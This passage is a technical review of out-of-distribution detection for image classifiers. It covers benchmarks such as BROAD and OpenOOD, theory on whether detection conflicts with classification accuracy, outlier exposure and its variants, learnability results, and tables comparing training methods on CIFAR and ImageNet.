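That ability is limited, however. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.18% of the standard known images but only 54.35% of the full-spectrum mixture. The classifier would therefore mislabel many of the restyled images that a detector flags, and a user who cares about errors might want the warning.

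In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue for flagging such images more generally, because raising a warning can be easier than finding the right label. Some applications also need to recognise computer-generated pictures even when the classifier labels them correctly. Their benchmark, BROAD, covers new classes, adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool the network), synthetic images, severe corruptions and pictures with several known objects.

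No single detector handles all five types well. With a vision transformer, the energy score has an AUROC of 95.52% on new classes and 83.83% on corruptions, but only 65.91% on synthetic images. A Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers does best on corruptions, at 95.55%, but its AUROC on pictures with several known objects is 26.06%, far worse than chance. Combining several scores in one statistical model raised the average over the five types from 77.56%, for the best single detector, to 84.42%.

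Whether a detector should flag a picture with several known objects depends on the definition of out-of-distribution. Guille-Escuret and colleagues want it to flag a picture with both a knife and a hat, because a security system might label the picture "hat" and let the knife through. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, either object makes the same picture in-distribution, so flagging it is a mistake.

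## Theory: when detection and classification conflict

The word "trade-off" covers three different situations, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

One is that retraining a network to detect unseen classes may make it label known images less accurately. Only training-based detectors carry this risk.

A rejection threshold also turns away some known images. Suppose a classifier labels 76% of known images correctly and the threshold rejects 5% of all known images. If the rejections fall at random, 0.95 × 76% = 72.2% of known images are both accepted and correctly labelled. If the detector rejects only mislabelled images, the figure stays at 76%, and accuracy among the accepted images rises to 80%. If it rejects only correctly labelled images, the figure falls to 71%. ID accuracy is 76% in all three cases. The MSP rejects images that the classifier is unsure about, which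 are often mislabelled, so it should reject fewer correctly labelled images than random rejection would.

The number of known images a detector must reject also depends on how near the unseen images are to the known ones. With the toy scores used earlier to explain AUROC, a detector must reject two of the four known images to catch all four near-OOD images, but it can catch all four far-OOD images without rejecting any known ones.

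When researchers compare separately trained networks, the more accurate one may be the worse detector. That alone doesn't show that higher accuracy caused the worse detection, since the networks may also differ in architecture, training data and other ways.

### What a classifier has no reason to keep

Training for classification rewards a network only for telling the known classes apart. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a toy problem. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$ completely. It gives the same answer for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from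 the training average.

Whether a detector should flag that input can't be determined from the training data, because it depends on what $x_2$ measures. If the two numbers are medical readings, a doctor would want the input flagged, but if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

Winkens and colleagues trained a small network on a similar problem, in which $x_1$ alone separates two classes but detecting the outliers also requires $x_2$. After ordinary supervised training, a detector using the network's features had an AUROC of 0.67. Adding contrastive training raised it to 1.00, because the features now had to preserve $x_2$.

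Neither example shows that detection must reduce accuracy. Supervised training neither rewards nor penalises the network for keeping $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a practical conflict. A network that has to respond to every change in its input must also represent changes unrelated to the class, which can make classification harder.

Their own remedy is a penalty that keeps the network's output from changing too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. They acknowledge that it has no effect in directions perpendicular to the one in which the output changes fastest. In the toy problem, a network could therefore satisfy the penalty by responding to $x_1$ alone and still miss the outlier. They found the penalty helped in practice, but call their explanation speculative.

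The same thing can happen with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but when they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and nothing in the task required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

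Class labels can help detection. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared training with and without labels. Their theory treats images as points in a network. Without labels, links connect altered copies of the same photograph, and labels add links between images of the same class. They prove a bound on how much the labels help, and the benefit is greatest when the unseen images are close to the known ones. On CIFAR-100, labels improved AUROC by 12.3% in the near case and 6.06% in the far case.

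The two findings are compatible. In an example from Du and colleagues, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the unseen class is a third breed, the Scottish Fold. A classifier that separates the two known breeds must use the kind of detail that also identifies the third, while one that separates cats from airplanes and trucks need not. Labels probably help near-OOD detection when the differences between known classes are about as fine as those between known and new classes.

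### The ideal solution of outlier exposure

Mathematically, an ideal network would lose no accuracy from outlier exposure. The method still seems to create a more direct conflict, because it trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on some images and high-confidence predictions on others that may look much the same.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tune a classifier to minimise the sum of two terms:

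$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log q_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(x)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes and $q_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for image $x$. The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over known images with their correct labels $y$. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term, averaged over the training outliers, is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used 0.5 for images, which they chose to keep the effect on accuracy negligible.

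To find the ideal solution, write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for the density of known images at $x$, meaning how common images like $x$ are among them, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the density of training outliers. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that a known image at $x$ belongs to class $k$. The loss then becomes a single integral over all possible images:

$$L = -\int \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(x)\,\log q_k(x)\,dx, \qquad a_k(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\eta_k(x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

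An ideal network can choose its probabilities separately for each image, so it is enough to minimise $-\sum_k a_k \log q_k$ at one $x$, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ enforces that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_k$ to zero gives $-a_k/q_k + \beta = 0$, so $q_k = a_k/\beta$. Since the $q_k$ add up to one, $\beta$ must equal the sum of the $a_k$. The $\eta_k$ also add up to one, so that sum is $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and

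$$q_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\eta_k(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result. It is easier to read after defining $w(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/[p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)]$, the weighted share of images at $x$ that are known:

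$$q_k(x) = w(x)\,\eta_k(x) + \frac{1-w(x)}{K}$$

The ideal network mixes the ordinary class probabilities, with weight $w$, and a uniform distribution. The weight is 1 where there are no outliers, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and 0 where there are only outliers, which gives every class $1/K$. In between, confidence falls, but the difference between any two classes, $q_j - q_k = w(\eta_j - \eta_k)$, keeps its sign. The top class therefore stays the same wherever known images occur, so ID accuracy does not change.

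The table shows this for ten classes, where the top class has $\eta = 0.9$ and the other nine share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Weight of outliers relative to known images at $x$ | Top class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

When outliers and known images have equal weight, confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but the top class is still far ahead of the others. The top class keeps a small lead even when outliers outweigh known images 99 to 1.

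The formula also shows a weakness of confidence as a detection score. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The common side looks the same for every country, so the correct class probabilities are all $1/K$, and $q_k = 1/K$ whatever the value of $w$. If the training outliers are poker chips, they also get $1/K$. The network's confidence then can't separate these coins from the chips, although they look nothing alike. A network with an extra class for outliers could separate them easily, because its output for that class doesn't depend on which country issued the coin.

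### Why near outliers should strain training more

Any loss of ID accuracy must therefore come from the ways a real network falls short of the ideal one. A real network learns from a finite number of images, can represent only some functions, and may stop training before it finds the best of them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues warn that convergence to the ideal solution can be extremely slow. All three problems should be worse when the outliers resemble known images.

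With finite data, outliers can cause classification errors by shrinking the gap between class probabilities. Suppose a blurry photograph has a true probability of 0.5 of being a deer and 0.4 of being a horse. The gap is 0.10 without outliers, 0.05 when $w=0.5$, and 0.01 when $w=0.1$. If the network misjudges the gap by 0.02, the predicted label stays the same in the first two cases but can change in the third. Far outliers leave $w$ close to 1 at every known image, so the gap hardly changes.

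Limited capacity matters even when no outlier looks exactly like a known image. A photograph of a leopard can usually be distinguished from one of a cat, so an ideal network could be confident about the cat and give the leopard uniform probabilities. But a real network can do this only if its features separate the two similar images. If its features are almost the same for both, it has to give both similar probabilities, somewhere between confident and uniform. Separating photographs from digits requires much less detail.

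The two terms also update the same weights during training. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives an outlier a top probability of 0.9. The derivative of the outlier loss with respect to the top logit is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the outlier term lowers that logit. If a cat image has nearly the same features, the update also lowers the network's confidence on the cat, and the classification term has to restore it. With far outliers, the network can use separate features for detection and classification, so the updates interfere less. But learning to tell leopards from cats may also give the network better features for classifying cats. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

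Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a related result for images of known classes under a covariate shift, such as blur or noise. The error on these images has a lower limit that rises as the network becomes less certain about unseen classes. The limit is stronger when the unseen images resemble the altered known ones. "Error" here means the classification loss, not the share of wrong labels. When confidence in the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69, even though the label is still right. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that accuracy must fall, and it doesn't cover ordinary ID accuracy. Training experiments are needed to find out whether networks lose accuracy in practice.

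### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what an algorithm can learn from known images alone, without the outliers used in outlier exposure. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training images, gets as close as one likes to the performance of the best classifier in its family. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and unseen images under consideration.

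For a classifier $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be its average error on known images, counting both wrong labels and wrongful rejections, and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on unseen images. If a share $\alpha$ of all images is unseen, learnability requires

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

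where $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any classifier in the family can approach. On the right-hand side, one classifier may specialise in known images and another in unseen ones. The condition says that a single classifier must be able to do both jobs as well as the two specialists.

This condition fails when known and unseen images overlap. Suppose that a fifth of the known images are indistinguishable from a fifth of the unseen ones, and that all other images are easy. A specialist that never rejects makes no errors on known images, and one that always rejects makes none on unseen images, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single classifier must either reject the overlapping known images or accept the overlapping unseen ones. If half of all images are unseen, its error is at least 0.1. Rejecting the overlapping images is better than accepting them when unseen images are common but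 worse when they are rare, and a training set of known images contains no information about how common unseen images are.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unseen images are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. For example, a dog classifier might be given images of either wolves or foxes. If some huskies are indistinguishable from wolves, the best ranking for detecting wolves gives those huskies low scores, while the best ranking for detecting foxes gives low scores to dogs that look like foxes. No single ranking is best for both, and no one can tell from photographs of dogs which animal will appear.

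Removing the overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because unseen images might still lie arbitrarily close to known ones or in any gap between the training examples. For fully connected networks (a simple standard design), Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network can learn it. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images.

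The result for far-OOD images is more encouraging. If every input from an unseen class is at least some fixed distance from every input from a known class, detection is learnable under fairly mild conditions, and the KNN score is one method that works. With enough training images, almost every new image from a known class has training neighbours closer than that distance, while no image from an unseen class does. In practice, the network's features must also preserve this gap, and the example of dogs and cats shows that they may not.

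Fang and colleagues say only that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, because some near-OOD tasks involve overlap, and they leave the general question open. Leopards and cats are similar but seldom indistinguishable, so the overlap theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. It applies more clearly to contaminated test sets, where pictures of the same known object can appear among both the known and the OOD images. The conflict in these theorems is over which images to reject, and they don't imply that a network must mislabel more of the known images it accepts.

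The requirement of a single guaranteed rate is also strict. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes it from non-uniform learnability, a weaker notion that allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this notion, meaning that more data would eventually be enough, although no single amount is enough for every case. The paper also gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

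### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues make a broader case against detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier's prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and they argue that no adjustment to the score can remove this mismatch.

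They divided the errors of feature-based scores into two main parts. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unseen images, which a real detector could never do, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than 5% even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. They then restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that worked best for a given unseen set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so a large part of the error comes from irrelevant directions, the problem that Ren and colleagues had found with the same score.

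The useful directions differ from one test set to another. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that test set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This helps explain why near and far scores can rank detectors differently, since a fixed way of measuring distance works better for some unseen images than for others.

However, the experiment sets a limit only for linear classifiers that use the last layer's features, so it does not show that the first part is irreducible for other feature-based detectors. The Mahalanobis and KNN scores can draw curved boundaries through the features, which a linear classifier cannot. Earlier layers may also retain information that the last layer has lost.

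Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separate ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels from the unseen images in ImageNet-OOD. AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier naturally has low confidence on a picture that shows both a desk and a lamp, even though the picture is in-distribution. The euro coins are an extreme case of the same problem.

They also found that logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those pictures show zebras, a known class.

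Li and colleagues don't think the usual remedies solve the problem. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as the known training data grow, while the number of unseen classes stays the same. Estimating how common an image is among the known ones, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, isn't enough either. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unseen ones follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the known inputs, −3 looks more suspicious than 2 because it is rarer, even though −3 is far more likely to be a known input than an unseen one.

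The argument shows why these detectors can fail, but not that they usually do. A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful if that quantity tends to differ between known and unseen images, as the benchmark results show it often does. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, which generally improves detection, though they don't consider it a full solution.

They instead want a method that estimates the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. In the notation used for outlier exposure, with $\lambda$ set to the ratio of unseen to known images, that probability is $1 - w(x)$. This probability depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, so someone has to decide in advance what the unseen images will be like. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers.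 It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

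## Training experiments: what detection gains cost in accuracy

Theory doesn't settle whether training a real network to detect unseen images makes it less accurate on known ones. In the broadest test, OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues measured near AUROC, far AUROC and ID accuracy for each training-based detector on the same images they used for the ordinary classifier. The baseline is the ordinary classifier with the MSP as its score. The figures below are again averages over three training runs.

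| Known classes | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 77.76% | 77.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 90.13% | 86.37% |

The next table gives the change from this baseline, in percentage points, for ten training-based detectors. Each cell lists near AUROC, far AUROC and accuracy. Only the first four methods train on outlier images.

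| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | +6.8 / +5.3 / −0.4 | +8.0 / +3.7 / −0.4 | +1.5 / −1.1 / −0.6 |
| MCD | +3.0 / +0.3 / −0.1 | −3.2 / −3.0 / −1.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 / −0.3 |
| MixOE | +0.7 / +1.2 / −0.5 | +0.7 / −1.4 / −2.1 | −0.7 / −1.9 / −0.7 |
| UDG | +1.9 / +3.3 / −2.7 | −2.3 / +1.8 / −5.7 | −9.0 / −8.0 / −18.3 |
| RotPred | +4.7 / +5.9 / +0.3 | −3.8 / +10.6 / −1.2 | −1.8 / +2.4 / 0.0 |
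| LogitNorm | +4.3 / +6.0 / −0.8 | −1.8 / +3.8 / −0.9 | −0.7 / +2.9 / −0.3 |
| G-ODIN | +1.1 / +4.8 / −0.4 | −3.1 / +7.9 / −2.8 | −6.1 / +2.2 / −1.8 |
| VOS | −0.3 / +0.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +3.6 / −0.1 | −0.8 / +0.9 / −0.1 |
| ARPL | −0.6 / −1.4 / −1.4 | −5.3 / −4.1 / −6.6 | −1.3 / −0.9 / −2.4 |
| CSI | +1.5 / +1.3 / −3.9 | −8.8 / −11.5 / −15.7 | not tested |

Accuracy rose in only one of these 29 cases and stayed level in another. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual drop as slight, within one point. That description fits CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but on CIFAR-100 seven of the ten methods lost more than a point.

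The largest accuracy losses, more than 15 points each, were from CSI on CIFAR-100 and UDG on ImageNet-200. In both cases, detection of near and far out-of-distribution images also became much worse.

### Outlier exposure

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with outlier exposure (OE) were slightly less accurate than those trained without it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.06% to 94.63%, or about 39 more mistakes on 9,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 77.25% to 76.84%. The OE networks' accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on CIFAR-100, so chance could explain much of either drop. The ImageNet-200 drop, from 86.37% to 85.82%, is harder to attribute to chance because accuracy varied less between runs.

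The detection gains on CIFAR are large by comparison. OE raised near AUROC to 94.82% on CIFAR-10 and 88.30% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, no post-hoc detector in the benchmark's main results passed 81.05%. But much of the CIFAR-100 result is due to training outliers that resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. With the MSP, the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier scores 78.47% on CIFAR-10 and 82.07% on Tiny ImageNet. If OE had left the CIFAR-10 score unchanged, it would have needed about 98% on Tiny ImageNet to average 88.30%.

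On ImageNet-200, near AUROC rose only from 83.34% to 84.84%, and far AUROC fell from 90.13% to 89.02%. The training outliers came from the same database as SSB-hard, one of the near test sets, so a shared source was not enough to produce a large gain.

Two variants use the same outliers with less success. MCD gives the classifier several output heads and trains them to disagree on outliers. MixOE blends known images with outliers, pixel by pixel, and trains the network to lose confidence gradually as the outlier's share grows. On CIFAR-100, MixOE lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and raised near-OOD detection by 0.7, while MCD lowered all three measures.

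The amount of accuracy lost also depends on the known classes. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) trained two convolutional networks with OE on four datasets. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which both CIFAR datasets were selected. They shrank the photographs in Food-101, which show 101 dishes, to CIFAR size. The table gives accuracy before and after adding OE.

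| Known classes | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13% → 94.99% | 95.54% → 95.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.94% → 75.93% | 79.28% → 76.58% |
| SVHN | 96.36% → 96.49% | 96.67% → 96.69% |
| Food-101 | 42.42% → 46.88% | 44.92% → 45.00% |

Only CIFAR-100 shows a clear loss on both networks. One likely reason is that a collection of 80 million web images contains many pictures of the 100 known classes, so OE would train the network to be unsure about the same kinds of object it must learn to classify. CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection and shows no consistent loss, perhaps because its ten broad classes are easier to keep apart. The gain on Food-101 is harder to interpret. The DenseNet labels only 42% of the shrunken food images correctly, so it may benefit from any extra images, but the Wide ResNet barely improved.

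The drop in accuracy from OE can also look much smaller when the ordinary network is weak. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.19 points, using a different Wide ResNet and outliers from the same collection. But that team's ordinary network had an accuracy of 76.01%, over three points below Techapanurak and colleagues'. The two teams' OE networks were less than a point apart, at 75.82% and 76.58% respectively.

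### Gains on far images, losses on near ones

RotPred can improve detection without reducing accuracy. It adds a second output that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and the detector combines this with the ordinary classification output. On CIFAR-10, near AUROC rose to 92.68%, far AUROC to 96.62% and accuracy to 95.35%. Accuracy varied by about half a point between runs, so it is safest to conclude only that it did not fall.

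On CIFAR-100, RotPred had the highest far AUROC of any method, 88.40%, but its near AUROC fell to 76.43%. The rotation task may explain this difference. The network should have trouble detecting rotation in a close-up of bark, which has no right way up, but if it can orient known animals, it can probably orient an unseen one too.

G-ODIN shows the same split at a higher price. It computes each logit as a fraction:

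$$z_k(x) = \frac{n_k(x)}{d(x)}$$

In G-ODIN, the numerator $n_k$ measures how well the image matches class $k$. The denominator $d$ is the same for every class and scales the network's confidence for the whole image. On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN raised far AUROC from 77.76% to 85.67%, but accuracy fell to 74.46% and near AUROC fell to 77.15%.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which class has the highest logit, so the accuracy loss must come from the way the rest of the network trains. Techapanurak and colleagues tested a related design, which computes logits from the angle between the features and each class's weights, regardless of their lengths. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with DenseNet and 2.6 with Wide ResNet. The constraint on the last layer is therefore a plausible cause of the loss.

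LogitNorm constrains the logits in another way. An ordinary network can keep reducing its training loss on an image it already labels correctly, simply by making all the logits larger. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98 without any new evidence about the class. LogitNorm removes this option by dividing the logit vector by its own length, with a constant $\tau$ that sets the scale:

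$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\tau \lVert z \rVert}$$

On CIFAR-10, this raised near AUROC to 92.33% and far AUROC to 96.74%, while accuracy fell to 94.30%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it improved far detection by about 3 to 4 points but slightly worsened both near detection and accuracy.

On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods that train without outliers. Seven beat the ordinary classifier's far AUROC, but none matched its near AUROC. G-ODIN, for example, lost some accuracy and became better at detecting far out-of-distribution images but worse at detecting near ones, which are the most likely to fool the classifier. A paper that reported only accuracy and far AUROC would leave out the decline in near detection.

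On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used the original developers' trained networks where they could, and otherwise fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data). RotPred reached 76.55% accuracy and LogitNorm 76.45%, against 76.18% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network did not get this extra training, so these small gains are weak evidence that either method helps classification.

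### Inventing outliers among the features

VOS needs no outlier images because it generates outliers in feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, samples points from the low-density edges, and trains the network to give those points a different energy score from known images. On CIFAR-100, this training reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and near AUROC was 80.93%. The energy score on an ordinary classifier reaches 80.91%, so the near gain over the MSP comes from the choice of score. The training may explain the gain on the far group, where VOS scored 81.32% and the energy score on an ordinary classifier reached 79.77%.

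Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, place the invented points more deliberately. Their method, GCOS, moves away from the class average along directions in which the class's features hardly vary. It stops where the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out known images, so that the points are unusual for the class but not extremely far away.

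With CIFAR-10 as the known set, VOS and GCOS both had a mean AUROC of 90.77% over four test sets. VOS did better on CIFAR-100, the only near set of the four (87.08% against 82.48%), but GCOS did better on scenes (92.3% against 89.1%) and textures (90.19% against 88.34%).

GCOS did better on a finer test, in which a classifier trained on ten dog breeds had to flag images of five similar breeds. AUROC was 88.35% for the energy score on the ordinary network, 99.25% for VOS and 99.55% for GCOS. But over five training runs GCOS averaged 97.39%, with a standard deviation of 2.11 points, so the experiment supports a gain over ordinary training but not a lead over VOS. The evidence on how GCOS affects main-task accuracy comes from object detection, where mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure, was 48.8 for GCOS and 48.7 for an ordinary detector.

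### When everything gets worse

UDG assumes that a pool of unlabelled extra images may contain known objects as well as unseen ones, which is more realistic than OE's assumption. It clusters the images, uses the clusters to separate known objects from unseen ones, and adds an unsupervised training task. With UDG, accuracy on ImageNet-200 fell from 86.37% to 68.11%. Near AUROC fell to 74.30% and far AUROC to 82.09%.

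Zhang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. One possible reason is that the method doesn't suit the benchmark, whose training outliers contain no known classes by design. Any outlier that the clustering assigns to a known class is therefore an error that the network trains on.

CSI, which relies on contrastive training, reached only 61.60% accuracy on CIFAR-100. ARPL, which learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside a class and pushes the class away from it, reached 70.70%. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' own settings where possible, and settings chosen for one dataset can work badly on another. These low accuracies are better evidence that the methods are fragile than that detection and accuracy conflict. A network that has learned its known classes poorly also has little basis for recognising an unknown one.

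### Repairing outlier exposure

Wu and colleagues identify three ways training on outliers can interfere with classification. They examine OE and the version of energy training that raises the energy score on known images and lowers it on outliers.

Outlier Exposure (OE) makes contradictory updates when the network is confident about an outlier. It lowers the top logit but raises the logit of every class whose predicted probability is below an even share, even though the image doesn't belong to those classes either.

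Energy training creates a more direct contradiction, because it affects the known images themselves. Raising the energy score of a cat photograph means raising all its logits, including the one for dog, which the classification loss is trying to lower. If the energy term has weight $\lambda$, the combined derivative for a wrong class with predicted probability $q_k$ is

$$q_k - \lambda q_k = (1-\lambda)\,q_k$$

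so the pressure against wrong classes weakens by a fraction $\lambda$.

Wu and colleagues call the second problem false likelihood. A logit keeps growing as the features move further in a class's direction, even beyond where the class's own images lie. If the logit is the value of one feature, and images of the class typically have a value of 5, an outlier with a value of 20 gets a logit four times as high as a typical image of the class.

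The third problem arises because OE pushes the features of outliers towards the region between the classes during training. On the way, even outliers that started far from the known images can mix with them and then make training harder in the same way that near outliers do.

Their remedy, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), replaces each logit with a negative squared distance to a learned class centre $m_k$:

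$$s_k(x) = -(h - m_k)^\top A\,(h - m_k)$$

The matrix $A$, which is also learned, sets how much each direction counts. Known images move towards their own centre, and outliers move away from the nearest one through the loss

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\log\left(1 - e^{\max_k s_k(x)}\right)$$

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the nearest centre has a loss of about 2.35. At a squared distance of 3, the loss is only 0.05, so outliers that are already far away have little effect on training.

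Wu and colleagues compared ICE with OE and energy training in two settings, fine-tuning an already trained classifier for ten epochs and training one from scratch for 100 epochs. The known classes are from CIFAR-10. The near test set is CIFAR-100, and the far result is an average over five other datasets.

| Training | ID accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE, fine-tuned | 95.23% | 93.04% | 98.40% |
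| OE, from scratch | 94.88% | 94.79% | 98.97% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 95.88% | 93.81% | 98.78% |
| Energy, from scratch | 94.13% | 94.44% | 99.10% |
| ICE, fine-tuned | 96.02% | 94.90% | 98.96% |
| ICE, from scratch | 96.38% | 95.13% | 99.16% |

The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 95.11%, so fine-tuning removed the accuracy loss from OE and energy training. The low learning rate probably preserves what the network has already learned. However, fine-tuning also weakened detection, mainly on near images. For OE, it lowered near AUROC by 1.75 points and far AUROC by 0.57 points.

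When trained from scratch, ICE was 1.3 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier, a gain several times larger than the variation between runs that Zhang and colleagues saw on the same dataset. Much of this gain may come from avoiding contradictory updates. When Wu and colleagues kept the ordinary last layer but replaced the energy loss with one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, accuracy rose from 94.13% to 95.81%. When they kept the energy loss and changed only the last layer, accuracy was 93.95%.

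The near scores are probably too high for all three methods. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the networks may well have trained on pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes that were supposed to be unseen in the test.

Techapanurak and colleagues made outliers by damaging known images with blur, noise and other corruptions. When they treated every damaged image as an outlier, a Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. A lightly blurred apple is still an apple, so a network that learns to give it low confidence will also give clean apples lower confidence.

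They then set the true class's target probability to the accuracy that an ordinary classifier keeps under the same corruption. If it still labels 60% of the corrupted images correctly, the true class gets 0.6 and the other 99 classes share the remaining 0.4. Accuracy recovered to 79.21%, and FPR95, averaged over the test sets, was 14% compared with 75% for the ordinary network. But several of those sets were resized copies whose artefacts make detection easy, and training on damaged images could well teach a network to notice such artefacts. FPR95 also had a standard deviation of 27 points, mostly because of differences between test sets, so the average is weak evidence about detection of near-OOD images.

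### Four ways to train a classifier

The methods above add something to ordinary training. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) instead replaced the classification loss. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four objectives and tested the resulting models on the OpenOOD v1.5 sets.

Cross-entropy is the standard loss. Prototype loss learns a central point for each class and pulls the class's images towards it. Triplet loss takes three images, two of one class and one of another, and requires the different-class pair to be further apart than the same-class pair by a fixed margin. Average precision (AP) loss trains each class's score to rank that class's images above all others.

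| Known classes | Objective | ID accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87% | 91.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93% | 88.80% | 92.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94% | 80.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95% | 79.85% |
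| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95% | 80.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21% | 79.32% | 77.68% |
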